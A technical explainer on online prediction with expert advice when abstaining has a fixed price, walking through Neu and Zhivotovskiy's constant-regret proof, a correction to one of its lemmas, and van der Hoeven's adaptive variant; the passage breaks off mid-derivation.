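# Fast rates for online prediction when abstaining has a fixed price

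## Prediction in rounds, regret and the option to abstain

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in online learning, the part of machine learning theory about programs that must act while their data are still arriving. In each of many rounds, a learner sees the opinions of a fixed panel of advisers, answers a yes-or-no question, and then learns the right answer. Researchers study how close the learner can come to the best adviser's record without knowing in advance which adviser that will be or assuming anything about where the questions come from. The classic work goes back to Hannan in 1957 and Cover in 1965.

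A learner that must answer every round can fall behind the best adviser by an amount that grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, proved that this gap stays below a constant if the learner may abstain at a fixed loss, even one only slightly less than half the loss from a mistake.

### The game

The game has N experts and lasts T rounds. In this literature, an expert is any fixed source of advice, human or program, that predicts 0 or 1 in each round. Each round runs as follows.

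1. The N experts announce their predictions.
2. The learner, having seen them, answers 0, answers 1 or abstains. It may use random numbers to decide.
3. The environment, which is the field's name for whatever produces the labels, reveals the true label, 0 or 1.
4. The learner pays nothing for a right answer, 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention. Each expert pays 1 if its prediction was wrong.

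The abstention price c is less than 1/2. In the basic version of the game, it is fixed and the learner knows it from the start.

The environment reveals the label in step 3 even if the learner abstained, so the learner can still see which experts were right and reassess them. Not every application satisfies this assumption, but some do. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. Abstaining means waiting until the program has evaluated the condition, which reveals the correct branch whether or not the processor guessed. Medical screening can work in a similar way. *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Yuan and Wegkamp, 2010) describes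 screening patients with inexpensive clinical measures and using a more expensive study for ambiguous cases. If that study settles the patient's disease status, abstaining also reveals the label.

Blanchard and colleagues use a different rule for abstentions instead of a fixed price, as does Montasser (2026) in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*. In their model, an adversary inserts arbitrary inputs into a stream of ordinary random ones, and an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary, which the learner never finds out. Mistakes and abstentions are counted separately, and the theorems describe how far a learner can reduce one by allowing more of the other. A fixed price combines both into a single sum, and the constant bound applies to that sum.

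The environment may know the learner's algorithm and choose each label to do the most damage, but it can't see the outcome of the learner's random draws. Neu and Zhivotovskiy adapt an example of Cover's to show why the learner needs this randomness. In the example, one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. The environment can work out a deterministic learner's answer in advance, so it makes every answer wrong, and it makes the same expert correct whenever the learner abstains. If the learner abstains in at least half of the T rounds, that expert makes no more mistakes than the learner, and the loss of c per abstention puts the learner at least cT/2 behind. If the learner abstains less often, it makes more than T/2 mistakes, while the better expert makes at most T/2. Adding the loss from abstentions again gives a gap of at least cT/2. With c = 0.4 and 1,000 rounds, the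 learner ends at least 200 behind the better expert.

### Regret, and a benchmark that never abstains

Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight, where the expectation runs over the learner's own random draws. In symbols,

R_T = max over experts i of E[ Σ_t (learner's loss in round t − loss of expert i in round t) ].

Each abstention adds c to the learner's loss, but the experts have no option to abstain. If the best expert errs in 300,000 of a million rounds, the benchmark is 300,000, even if that expert would have done better by abstaining on hard cases. A regret of 173 then means that the learner's mistakes plus c times its abstentions total 300,173. Regret can be negative if the learner does better than every expert.

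The learner can abstain and the experts cannot, but Neu and Zhivotovskiy argue that this advantage is too weak to explain the result by itself. If each abstention adds 0.49 to the loss, a learner that abstained in all of the million rounds would have a total loss of 490,000, which is 190,000 more than that of the expert in the example. Abstaining is barely better than tossing a coin, so the learner still has to find out which experts to trust.

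### Why a learner that must answer pays a square root

Take away the option to abstain, and let the environment flip a fair coin for each label. Whatever method the learner uses, each of its answers is wrong with probability one half, so it should expect T/2 mistakes. Each expert should expect T/2 mistakes too. But the experts' actual counts scatter around T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2, and regret compares the learner with the expert that happened to come out best. If the experts' predictions are themselves independent coin flips, the luckiest of N experts makes fewer than T/2 mistakes by about

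√(T log N / 2),

where log is the natural logarithm. None of these experts has any skill. Hindsight simply picks out the luckiest one, and the learner had no way to know which it would be. Now, this is an average over all the sequences that the coin could have produced, so at least one definite sequence must cost the learner that much or more, and a guarantee meant to cover every sequence cannot be lower.

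For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the standard deviation of each expert's number of mistakes is 500. The best of 1,000 independent experts typically falls about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it makes roughly 1,620 fewer mistakes than the learner. The formula gives 1,858 because it becomes exact only as N and T grow. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, made the argument precise for finite T. They treat each expert's record as a random walk that goes up one step for a right prediction and down one step for a wrong one, and prove a lower bound on the expected height of the highest of N walks. The regret is at least half that height.

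Coin-flip labels are close to the worst case for a learner. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, prove that exponential weights, an algorithm that trusts each expert less after every mistake, keeps regret at or below √(T log N / 2) on every sequence. They also show that, for experts whose predictions do not depend on past labels, the smallest regret any learner can guarantee exactly equals the average lead of the best expert when the labels are coin flips. For example, take Cover's pair of experts, one always predicting 0 and the other always predicting 1. Over 100 rounds, some strategy makes at most 5 more expected mistakes than the better expert on every sequence, and any strategy makes at least 3 more on some sequence. The bound for exponential weights is tight, since Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights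 Algorithmic Families*, showed that the algorithm's worst-case regret is √(T log N / 2).

Regret of this order is called the slow rate. A fast rate is regret that either does not depend on T or grows only like log T.

### Chow's rule

The idea of charging a fixed price for abstention is much older than its use in online learning. It comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which starts from a far more comfortable position: the probability of each label is known. Suppose that, given what the learner sees, the likelier label has probability p*. Answering with that label costs 1 − p* on average, and abstaining costs c. So the learner should abstain exactly when 1 − p* is greater than c, that is, when the likelier label has probability under 1 − c. (If the two are equal, either choice will do.)

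At c = 0.2, this means answering only when one label has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. At c = 0.49, the learner abstains only if the more likely label has a probability below 0.51, and abstaining lowers its expected loss by at most 0.01.

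Abstaining cannot reduce the expected loss once c reaches 1/2. The more likely of two labels always has probability at least 1/2, so predicting it gives an expected loss of at most 1/2. Yuan and Wegkamp make the same point without label probabilities by noting that a learner can always guess with a fair coin, which gives an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the true label is.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit Chow's 1957 paper with deriving the best rule for two cases: when abstention has a fixed price, and when it is free but limited to a set fraction of cases. They credit his 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, with adding a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, which makes it possible to calculate an optimal system's error rate from its rejection rate alone.

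An online learner cannot apply Chow's rule, of course. It does not know the label probabilities, and against a hostile environment there may be no such probabilities to know. But the rule does show what abstention does to the coin-flip argument. On fair coin flips the best policy is to abstain every time, at a total cost of cT, where a learner that must answer expects to pay T/2. The regret is then roughly

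√(T log N / 2) − (1/2 − c)T.

The luckiest expert's lead grows like √T and the saving from abstention grows like T, so the saving eventually exceeds the lead. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, the regret in this formula rises to about 86 after some 8,600 rounds, then falls, dropping below zero at around 34,500 rounds. After a million rounds, the abstaining learner's total loss is more than 8,000 lower than the luckiest expert's. The peak regret is log N / (4(1 − 2c)), which does not depend on T.

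This covers only the case of pure noise. A real sequence may be noise in some stretches and perfectly predictable in others, or one expert may be right 51 percent of the time, and the learner is not told which case it faces. Showing that regret stays constant on every sequence requires an algorithm and a proof.

### Older routes to fast rates

Before 2020 there were two main ways to avoid the slow rate. One was to change the loss, so that the learner can answer with any number between 0 and 1 and its loss is a curved function of the distance to the label, such as the square. An answer of 1/2 then has a loss of 1/4 whichever label comes up, whereas a coin toss between 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1/2, so hedging helps. Vovk in 1990 and Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth in 1998 showed that with enough curvature a learner can hold its regret to order log N without using random numbers. Counting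 mistakes has no such curvature. If the loss is the distance itself, an answer of 1/2 has a loss of 1/2, the same as the coin toss has on average, so hedging gains nothing.

The other way is to restrict the data by assuming that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true label probability, P(Y = 1 | x) for a case x, is rarely close to one half. Assumptions of this kind are called margin assumptions, and two of them are common.

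Massart's condition is stricter. It requires |2P(Y = 1 | x) − 1| ≥ h for some fixed h > 0 and almost every case x. If h = 0.2, for example, the more likely label has a probability of at least 0.6 in each of these cases. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) reviews a form of the condition that also requires the best possible classifier to belong to the class the learner is choosing from. Under this form, a learner with a fixed sample of n cases has an excess error of order 1/(hn), up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√n without the condition.

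Tsybakov's condition allows some cases with label probability near 1/2 but limits how many. For every distance s, the probability of drawing a case whose label probability lies within s of 1/2 must be at most A·s^κ, for some constants A and κ. At κ = 0 and A = 1, this imposes no restriction. As κ grows, close cases become rarer, and in the limit the condition becomes Massart's. The resulting rates lie between slow and fast. For classifiers that may abstain, Yuan and Wegkamp use a version that limits cases with label probability near c or 1 − c, where Chow's rule changes its decision.

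Both conditions are claims about the world that a learner usually cannot check before it starts. A stream of fair coin flips violates both.

### The main bound

Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume neither curvature nor margins. The learner still answers 0 or 1, each mistake adds 1 to its loss, and an adversary may choose the labels. The only change is that the learner may also abstain. The closest earlier work on abstention in online learning, a 2018 paper by Cortes and colleagues, let the experts abstain too, hid the label after the learner abstained, and reached only the slow rate. In 2019, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy found the fast rate for learning from a fixed sample, using a quite different method. In 2020, Neu and Zhivotovskiy proved the fast rate for arbitrary sequences with a simple algorithm that combines exponential weights with a rule for abstaining when the experts are divided.

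For any N experts, any T rounds and any price c below 1/2, the regret satisfies

R_T ≤ the smaller of log N / (2(1 − 2c)) and √(T log N / 2).

The square-root term is the old guarantee for a learner that must answer, so the option to abstain never makes the guarantee worse. The constant term depends on the logarithm of the number of experts and on how far the price c lies below one half. The gap 1 − 2c plays the same role as h in Massart's condition, but the learner can know c directly, whereas h is a property of the data and hard to verify.

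With 1,000 experts, log N is about 6.9, and the bound comes to these figures:

| Rounds (T) | Must always answer | May abstain at c = 0.49 | May abstain at c = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 173 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 588 | 173 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 173 | 17 |

At c = 0.49 the constant term becomes the smaller one after about 8,600 rounds, and at c = 0.40 after fewer than 90. The constant grows slowly with the number of experts. Going from a thousand experts to a million doubles log N, which raises the constant at c = 0.49 from 173 to 345.

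Over a million rounds, a regret of 1,858 is less than 0.002 mistakes per round, so even a learner that must always answer comes close to the best expert in the long run. With abstention, the regret of 173 is less than 0.0002 per round. Regret measures loss relative to the best expert, so a learner with low regret can still have a high total loss. If every expert errs 40 percent of the time, a learner with a regret of 173 may have a total loss of 400,173.

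To get the smaller of the two terms in the bound, the learner has to choose its learning rate (how sharply an expert's weight drops after a mistake) to suit that term. For the constant term it needs to know only c, but to tell which term is smaller it must also know roughly how long the game will last. The bound is on expected loss, averaged over the learner's random draws, so a single run can turn out worse. Neu and Zhivotovskiy left a version that holds with high probability as an open improvement, and *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) later gave one for a slightly more general game.

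## How the algorithm turns a split vote into an abstention

Neu and Zhivotovskiy get the constant bound by changing only the step of exponential weights that turns the weights into an answer. The standard version already gives the square-root guarantee to a learner that cannot abstain.

### The algorithm

Before the first round, the learner picks a learning rate η and gives each of the N experts a weight of 1. Each round has four steps.

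1. The learner adds up the weight of the experts predicting 1 and divides it by the total weight. The result is the weighted vote, p_t.
2. It finds the label with the larger share of the weight. That share is p* = max(p_t, 1 − p_t), which is never below one half.
3. It abstains with probability 2(1 − p*). Otherwise it answers with the label from step 2.
4. It sees the true label and multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η).

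An expert with k mistakes so far therefore has a weight of e^(−ηk). At η = 0.04, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 3.9 percent, so an expert has to make about 17 more mistakes than a rival before its weight falls to half the rival's. The four steps don't use the price c. The learner uses it only to choose the learning rate η, which should be small when c is close to one half.

If the weight divides evenly between the two labels, the learner has no basis for choosing one and always abstains. If all the weight is on one label, it always answers. Between these cases, the probability of abstaining falls linearly from 1 to 0. As a result, if an abstention counts as 1/2, the learner's average output is exactly p_t. van der Hoeven (2020), in *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification*, uses the same rule with the labels −1 and 1 as part of a second proof of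 constant regret. The weighted average of the experts' predictions is then a number ŷ between −1 and 1, and the learner abstains with probability 1 − |ŷ|.

Under exponential weights, a learner that must answer draws one expert at random, with probability equal to that expert's share of the weight, and copies its prediction. With p_t = 0.7, it answers 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. This is equivalent to choosing the answer by a fair coin toss with probability 0.6 (0.3 for each answer) and answering 1 with the remaining probability of 0.4. The coin toss has an expected loss of 1/2. The abstaining learner replaces it with an abstention, which has a loss of c, and still answers 1 with probability 0.4.

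With c = 0.49, abstaining with probability 0.6 contributes 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294 to the expected loss in this round. If the label is 1, this is the entire expected loss, because the learner either abstains or answers correctly. If the label is 0, the learner is also wrong with probability 0.4, so its expected loss is 0.694. Copying a randomly drawn expert has an expected loss of 0.3 if the label is 1 and 0.7 if it is 0, so abstaining lowers the expected loss by 0.006 in both cases.

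The same calculation works for any split. Let r be the share of the weight on experts that turn out to be wrong. Copying a random expert has an expected loss of r. The coin-toss part of that learner's behavior has probability 2·min(r, 1 − r), and replacing the toss with an abstention saves 1/2 − c each time. The abstaining learner's expected loss is therefore

g(r) = r − (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r).

In this algorithm, the experts always answer, and abstentions come from disagreement among them. Montasser's algorithm also samples an expert by exponential weights, but its experts may abstain, and the learner abstains when the sampled expert does.

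### Charging the weights for what they lose

The proof never compares the learner with the best expert directly. It goes through an intermediate quantity called the mix loss, which measures how much of the total weight disappears in a round. If a share r of the weight is on wrong experts, step 4 leaves a fraction 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)) of the total, and the mix loss is

f(r) = −(1/η)·log(1 − r(1 − e^(−η))).

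In the worked round, η = 0.04. If the label is 1, the wrong experts hold 30 percent of the weight. Their weight falls by 3.9 percent, which reduces the total by about 1.18 percent and gives a mix loss of 0.2958. If the label is 0, the wrong experts hold 70 percent of the weight and the mix loss is 0.6958.

Lemma 3 in Neu and Zhivotovskiy's paper is a classic result that bounds M, the sum of the mix losses over the game. L* is the number of mistakes the best expert makes.

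- The total weight starts at N. Each round multiplies it by e^(−η × mix loss), so after T rounds it equals N·e^(−ηM).
- The best expert's own weight at that point is e^(−ηL*), and no single weight can exceed the total. So N·e^(−ηM) ≥ e^(−ηL*).
- Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives M ≤ L* + log N / η.

The total mix loss exceeds the best expert's loss by at most log N / η, regardless of the number of rounds. With 1,000 experts and η = 0.04, the bound is 173. The excess comes close to this bound when one expert ends up with nearly all the weight.

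If the learner's expected loss were equal to the mix loss, the proof would stop here, with constant regret. For a learner that must answer, it isn't. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, split the regret of exponential weights into two parts: the excess of the total mix loss over the best expert's loss, and the total difference between the learner's expected loss and the mix loss. They call the difference in a single round the mixability gap. It is never negative, and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits it to η/8. Adding up the two parts gives

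R_T ≤ log N / η + ηT/8.

The second term depends on T. Reducing η makes the gap smaller in every round, but it also makes the first term larger, since the learner takes longer to move its weight away from bad experts. The sum of the two terms is smallest when η = √(8 log N / T). For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, that is a learning rate of about 0.0074, and each term is about 929, for a total of 1,858.

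To achieve constant regret, a learner must remove the second term. It must keep its expected loss at or below the mix loss in each round, or make up any excess in other rounds.

### Comparing slopes

Lemma 4, the new step in Neu and Zhivotovskiy's proof, is the claim that the abstaining learner's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss if η is at most 2(1 − 2c). At c = 0.49, η can be at most 0.04.

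| Share of weight on wrong experts (r) | Expected loss, copying a random expert | Mix loss | Expected loss with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0982 | 0.0980 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2958 | 0.2940 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4950 | 0.4900 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6958 | 0.6940 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8982 | 0.8980 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rows between 0 and 1, copying a random expert gives a loss slightly above the mix loss, and abstaining gives one slightly below it. The gap between abstaining and the mix loss is widest at an even split, where the losses are 0.49 and 0.495. It is narrow near 0 and 1, so the proof has to address those cases.

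Plotted against r, the mix loss is a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and sags a little below the diagonal. The learner's expected loss also runs from 0 to 1, but along two straight lines. The first has slope 2c and goes from r = 0 to r = 1/2, where the loss is c, and the second has slope 2(1 − c) and goes from there to r = 1. A curve that sags in this way lies above each of its tangents. So the mix loss stays above both straight lines if it starts out at least as steeply as the first line and arrives no more steeply than the second. The slope of the mix loss is (1 − e^(−η))/η at r = 0 and (e^η − 1)/η at r = 1, which leaves two conditions:

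(1 − e^(−η))/η ≥ 2c and (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 2(1 − c).

The first condition holds whenever η ≤ 2(1 − 2c), because its left side is at least 1 − η/2. For the second condition, Neu and Zhivotovskiy use the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which is backwards. The left side expands to 1 + η/2 + η²/6 plus further positive terms, so it is always larger. At η = 0.04 the slope is 1.02027, but the condition requires it to be at most 1.02.

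The damage is small. At c = 0.49 and η = 0.04, the lemma fails only when more than about 98.7 percent of the weight is on wrong experts, and there the learner's expected loss exceeds the mix loss by less than one millionth. A slightly lower learning rate repairs the proof. Since (e^η − 1)/η is at most 1/(1 − η/2) for η below 2, both conditions hold whenever

η ≤ (1 − 2c)/(1 − c),

which at c = 0.49 means 0.0392 instead of 0.04. The constant term in the regret bound then becomes (1 − c)·log N / (1 − 2c). With 1,000 experts, that is 176 rather than 173 at c = 0.49, and 21 rather than 17 at c = 0.40. The correction matters more for low prices, and at c = 0 it doubles the constant. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's introduction has a looser bound, log N / (1 − 2c), which needs no correction.

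### From one round to the whole game

In each round, the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss, so its expected total loss is at most M, which is at most L* + log N / η. Hence R_T ≤ log N / η, which is Theorem 1. The bound in each round holds for every r between 0 and 1, so the theorem holds however the environment chooses the labels, and even if the experts' predictions aren't sensible.

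Corollary 2 adds the square-root term. Even when the learning rate is too high for Lemma 4, abstaining has no higher expected loss than copying a random expert, as long as c is at most one half. The older bound log N / η + ηT/8 therefore still applies, and a learner can use whichever argument gives the better guarantee.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy set η to the larger of 2(1 − 2c) and √(8 log N / T). Over a middle range of game lengths, this rule picks the rate with the weaker guarantee. With 1,000 experts, c = 0.49 and 20,000 rounds, the larger rate is about 0.053, and the older argument gives a bound of 263 for it. A rate of 0.0392 would give a bound of 176. The learner can avoid this problem by computing both bounds in advance and using the rate with the smaller one.

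Suppose the experts are Cover's pair of constant experts and every label is 1. With η = 0.04, the learner abstains in the first round because the weights are equal. As the wrong expert's weight falls, the learner abstains less often, and whenever it answers, it correctly answers 1. Over a long game, it abstains about 35 times in expectation, for an expected total loss of 17.2 at c = 0.49. The better expert has zero loss, so the regret is also 17.2, and the bound, log 2 / 0.04, is 17.3. The learner therefore incurs nearly all of the regret the bound allows while finding out which expert to trust. A learner that copied a random expert at the same learning rate would have an expected loss of 17.6, just over the bound.

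By contrast, the regret falls when the labels make the experts hard to tell apart. When the weight divides evenly, the learner's loss is 0.005 below the mix loss in each round, and this difference accumulates for as long as the split lasts.

### Why a tiny discount is enough

An option to abstain with a loss 0.01 below the expected loss of a coin toss serves the same purpose as a curved loss, which is to let the learner match the mix loss whichever label comes up. Losses that permit this are called mixable. In the form given in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the condition is that, for any weights on the experts, some single prediction has a loss no greater than the mix loss for every possible label. The general form also allows a constant factor in front of the mix loss, but constant regret requires that factor to be 1. Squared loss on numbers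 between −1 and 1 meets the condition with η = 1/2.

When the loss counts mistakes, the learner cannot always find an answer whose expected loss is at most the mix loss for both labels. An even split shows this. A learner that answers 1 with probability a has an expected loss of 1 − a if the label is 1 and a if the label is 0, and these add up to 1 for every a. At η = 0.04, the mix loss is 0.495 for either label, which adds up to only 0.99. The learner therefore exceeds the mix loss for at least one label, and the environment can choose that label. The expected loss of a randomized answer is the absolute loss, which is the distance between a and the label. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) also notes that no learning rate guarantees such an answer under this loss.

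An abstention lowers the sum. If the learner abstains with probability α, its expected losses for the two labels add up to

1 − α(1 − 2c).

At c = 0.49 and α = 1 that is 0.98, which is below 0.99. The amount by which the sum has to fall depends on η and goes to zero as η does, so any c below one half works. When the loss from abstaining is only 0.01 less than the expected loss of a coin toss, the learner uses a low learning rate, for which the mix loss lies only slightly below the straight line. A smaller gap would require a lower learning rate and give a larger constant, log N / η, but the constant would still not depend on T.

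If c is exactly 1/2, the discount is zero and the sum stays at 1, so no positive η works. Van der Hoeven's proof has the same limit, since it requires the loss from abstaining to be strictly less than the expected loss from random guessing.

*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* attributes to Vovk the result that a loss allows constant regret if and only if it is mixable.

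In that 2014 paper, predictions are probability distributions over the possible outcomes, and the curvature has to come from the loss. In the abstention game, the learner's loss in each round is still 0, 1 or c, and the curvature comes from how step 3 converts p_t into answers and abstentions. Neu and Zhivotovskiy point out that the same conversion could follow any other method of producing p_t.

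The sum of the two mix losses also sets the minimum abstention probability that the proof allows. In the worked round, with p_t = 0.7 and η = 0.04, the sum is 0.9916. If each abstention incurs a loss of 0.49, the learner must abstain with probability at least 0.42 to keep its expected loss within the mix loss for both outcomes. The algorithm abstains with probability 0.6, which is more than this minimum. Any rule that stays within the mix loss in every round must sometimes abstain.

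### Why the learner needs random numbers

Replacing the randomness in step 3 with a cutoff would make the algorithm simpler, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Such a rule would abstain if p* is below, say, 0.6, and otherwise give the majority answer. Cover's pair of experts shows how this rule fails, since any deterministic learner can end up at least cT/2 behind on them.

The experts start with equal weights, and η = 0.04. The learner abstains while the environment keeps making the label 1, so the expert that always predicts 1 is correct. After 11 such rounds, that expert's share of the weight passes the 0.6 cutoff, and the learner answers 1 for the first time. The environment can predict this answer, so it makes the label 0. The share drops back to just under 0.6, the learner abstains, and the environment returns to label 1. This lifts the share over the cutoff again, and the cycle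 repeats. Every two rounds, the learner makes one mistake and abstains once, for a loss of 1.49, while each expert makes one mistake. The learner therefore falls behind by 0.49 every two rounds, or 245 every 1,000 rounds. This is cT/2, and moving the cutoff to another value between one half and 1 changes only how long the cycle takes to begin.

On the same labels, the randomized learner has about 60 percent of the weight on one expert and abstains with probability 0.8 in every round, including the rounds in which the environment chooses the label to penalize an answer. Its expected loss is about 0.392 when that expert is right and 0.592 when it is wrong. Over two rounds, one of each kind, the total is 0.984, slightly less than either expert's loss of 1.

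### Where the algorithm departs from Chow's rule

At c = 0.49, a learner following Chow's rule answers whenever the more likely label has a probability above 0.51. The algorithm, however, still abstains 20 percent of the time when 90 percent of the weight is on one label.

If the probability of that label really were 0.9, answering would have an expected loss of 0.1. The algorithm's expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.49 for the abstentions plus 0.8 × 0.1 for the answers, or 0.178. The algorithm lacks the property that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls proper abstention, which means abstaining only when that is the optimal choice.

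But p* is a share of weight, which need not match the probability of the label. In the first round, 900 of 1,000 experts might predict 1 because they all copy the same unreliable source. Estimating true label probabilities is hard even with ordinary random data, especially for deep neural networks, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes. If Chow's rule uses p* in place of the probability, it becomes a cutoff rule with the cutoff at 0.51, and the environment can lead it through the cycle above.

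The extra abstentions are needed for the guarantee to hold on every sequence. If the learner answered without abstaining at p* = 0.9 and was wrong, it would lose 1 while the mix loss would be 0.898, and the proof doesn't allow for that difference. At η = 0.04, the learner must abstain with probability at least 0.18 to match the mix loss for both labels, so the algorithm's 0.2 is close to the minimum. Halving η would lower the minimum to about 0.09 but double log N / η.

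How long the learner keeps abstaining depends on why the experts disagree. If the same experts are always in the minority and are right only 10 percent of the time, their weight shrinks quickly. After another 100 rounds at η = 0.04, their share falls from 10 percent to about half a percent, and the learner abstains in roughly one round in a hundred.

The extra loss can last much longer if the experts take turns dissenting. Suppose a different tenth of them breaks with the majority in each round, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, and the experts' total losses stay equal. Each expert is then wrong in 18 percent of rounds: 9 percent when it follows a mistaken majority, and 9 percent when it dissents from a correct one. The algorithm's expected loss is 0.178 per round, slightly better than any expert's, so its regret is negative. A plain majority vote would have a loss of 0.1 per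 round. The algorithm can do worse than the majority vote because its guarantee compares it only with single experts, and no single expert is as good as the majority.

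## How often the learner abstains, and how reliable the bound is

The regret bound limits the learner's mistakes plus the price c times its abstentions, but it doesn't determine how that total divides between the two, and it holds only on average over the learner's random draws. A second proof of constant regret, by van der Hoeven, helps with both problems because each round's abstention probability appears directly in the proof. Van der Hoeven's learner also needs neither c nor the number of rounds, whereas Neu and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm needs c to set its learning rate.

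### A learning rate that sets itself

Van der Hoeven starts from AdaHedge, a version of exponential weights that de Rooij and colleagues developed for learners that cannot abstain. The usual tuning of exponential weights fixes the learning rate η in advance, assuming that the mixability gap, the difference between expected loss and mix loss, takes its largest possible value, η/8, in every round.

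AdaHedge measures the gap instead. After each round, the learner can calculate that round's gap from the weights and the experts' losses. It keeps a running total, Δ, and sets the learning rate for the next round to

η = log N / Δ.

This balances the total gap, Δ, against log N / η, the bound on the other part of the regret. De Rooij and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 2Δ. Before the first round Δ is zero, so η is infinite and the learner puts all its weight on the experts with the best record so far. If half of 1,000 experts are then wrong in the first round, the gap is 0.5 and the next learning rate is 13.8. At that rate, one mistake cuts an expert's weight to a millionth of what it was. The rate falls to 0.02 only after the gaps have added up to 345.

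How fast Δ grows depends on how much the experts disagree. If a share r of the weight is on wrong experts, the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights is r(1 − r). That is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 when 90 percent of the weight is on one label, and zero when the experts are unanimous. De Rooij and colleagues show that a round's gap divided by η is at most half this variance plus a third of the gap. Because Δ equals log N / η at the start of each round, this limits the growth of Δ². Adding up the rounds gives

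Δ² ≤ V log N + (1 + (2/3) log N)Δ,

where V is the sum of the variances. Solving for Δ and doubling the result gives the regret bound

R_T ≤ 2√(V log N) + (4/3) log N + 2.

The variance is never more than 1/4, so V is at most T/4. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 2,640, compared with 1,858 for a learner that knows T and tunes η to it. The bound still gives the slow rate for a learner that must answer.

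### Paying for disagreement with the discount

Van der Hoeven keeps AdaHedge's weights and adds the same abstention rule as before, so the learner abstains with probability 2·min(r, 1 − r). Compared with copying a random expert, this lowers the expected loss by (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r), the discount on abstention. The discount is largest in the rounds where the experts disagree most, which also add most to V. A round adds r(1 − r) to V, and this never exceeds min(r, 1 − r) because it equals min(r, 1 − r) times max(r, 1 − r), which is at most 1.

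The bound contains the square root of V, however, and the discount is an ordinary sum. To compare them, van der Hoeven uses the fact that, for every positive number a,

2√(V log N) ≤ log N / a + aV.

The learner never calculates a, which appears only in the proof. With a = 1 − 2c, each round's variance term adds (1 − 2c)·r(1 − r) to the bound, and the discount subtracts (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r), which is at least as much. For a 70–30 split and c = 0.49, the variance term adds 0.0042 and the discount subtracts 0.006. The discount therefore cancels the variance terms for any labels and any number of rounds.

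Van der Hoeven's Theorem 7 states the result:

R_T ≤ the smaller of log N / (1 − 2c) and 2√(V log N), plus (4/3) log N + 2.

The theorem also holds when the price changes from round to round, as long as it stays below one half. The highest price then replaces c. The experts may announce any number between 0 and 1, and each expert's loss is then the distance from its number to the label.

With 1,000 experts, the constant bound is 357 at c = 0.49 and 46 at c = 0.40. The corrected figures for Neu and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm are 176 and 21, so a learner that does not know the price has a bound about twice as large. But it can do far better on easy data. With Cover's pair of constant experts and every label equal to 1, the fixed learning rate of 0.04 led to about 35 expected abstentions and a loss of 17.2. AdaHedge starts with a much higher rate and abstains about 1.7 times in expectation, for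 a loss of 0.8.

Abstaining reduces a known weakness of AdaHedge. De Rooij and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a few hard early rounds lower the learning rate, which makes the weights more even and the later gaps larger. In their example, one of two experts takes a small early lead, and then the two alternate mistakes. Following the leader gives a regret of at most one, while AdaHedge's regret is close to the worst case. If the learner may abstain, more even weights also make it abstain more, and the discount offsets the growing gap.

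The same steps give a version of the bound in terms of A, the learner's expected number of abstentions. This version is not in van der Hoeven's paper, but it takes only one more line. In each round the variance is at most half the abstention probability, so V is at most A/2, and the discount adds up to (1/2 − c)A. Hence

R_T ≤ √(2A log N) − (1/2 − c)A + (4/3) log N + 2.

The formula for fair coin flips had the same form, with the number of rounds in place of A. On an arbitrary sequence, only the rounds in which the learner abstains count. At c = 0.49 with 1,000 experts, the right-hand side reaches its peak of 357 at about 34,500 abstentions and drops below zero at about 140,000.

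### A limit on the number of abstentions

Lemma 4 shows that the learner's expected loss under Neu and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm is at most the mix loss, which implies a tighter bound on the number of abstentions. Neu and Zhivotovskiy do not state this bound, so its derivation follows.

Their algorithm uses the price only to choose η. Suppose the learner chooses η as if the price were c′, halfway between c and 1/2. Under the corrected condition from the previous section, it can use

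η = (1 − 2c′)/(1 − c′) = 2(1 − 2c)/(3 − 2c),

which is slightly less than 1 − 2c. If each abstention really cost c′, the regret would be at most log N / η. The true price is lower by (1 − 2c)/4, and the learner saves that amount each time it abstains. So

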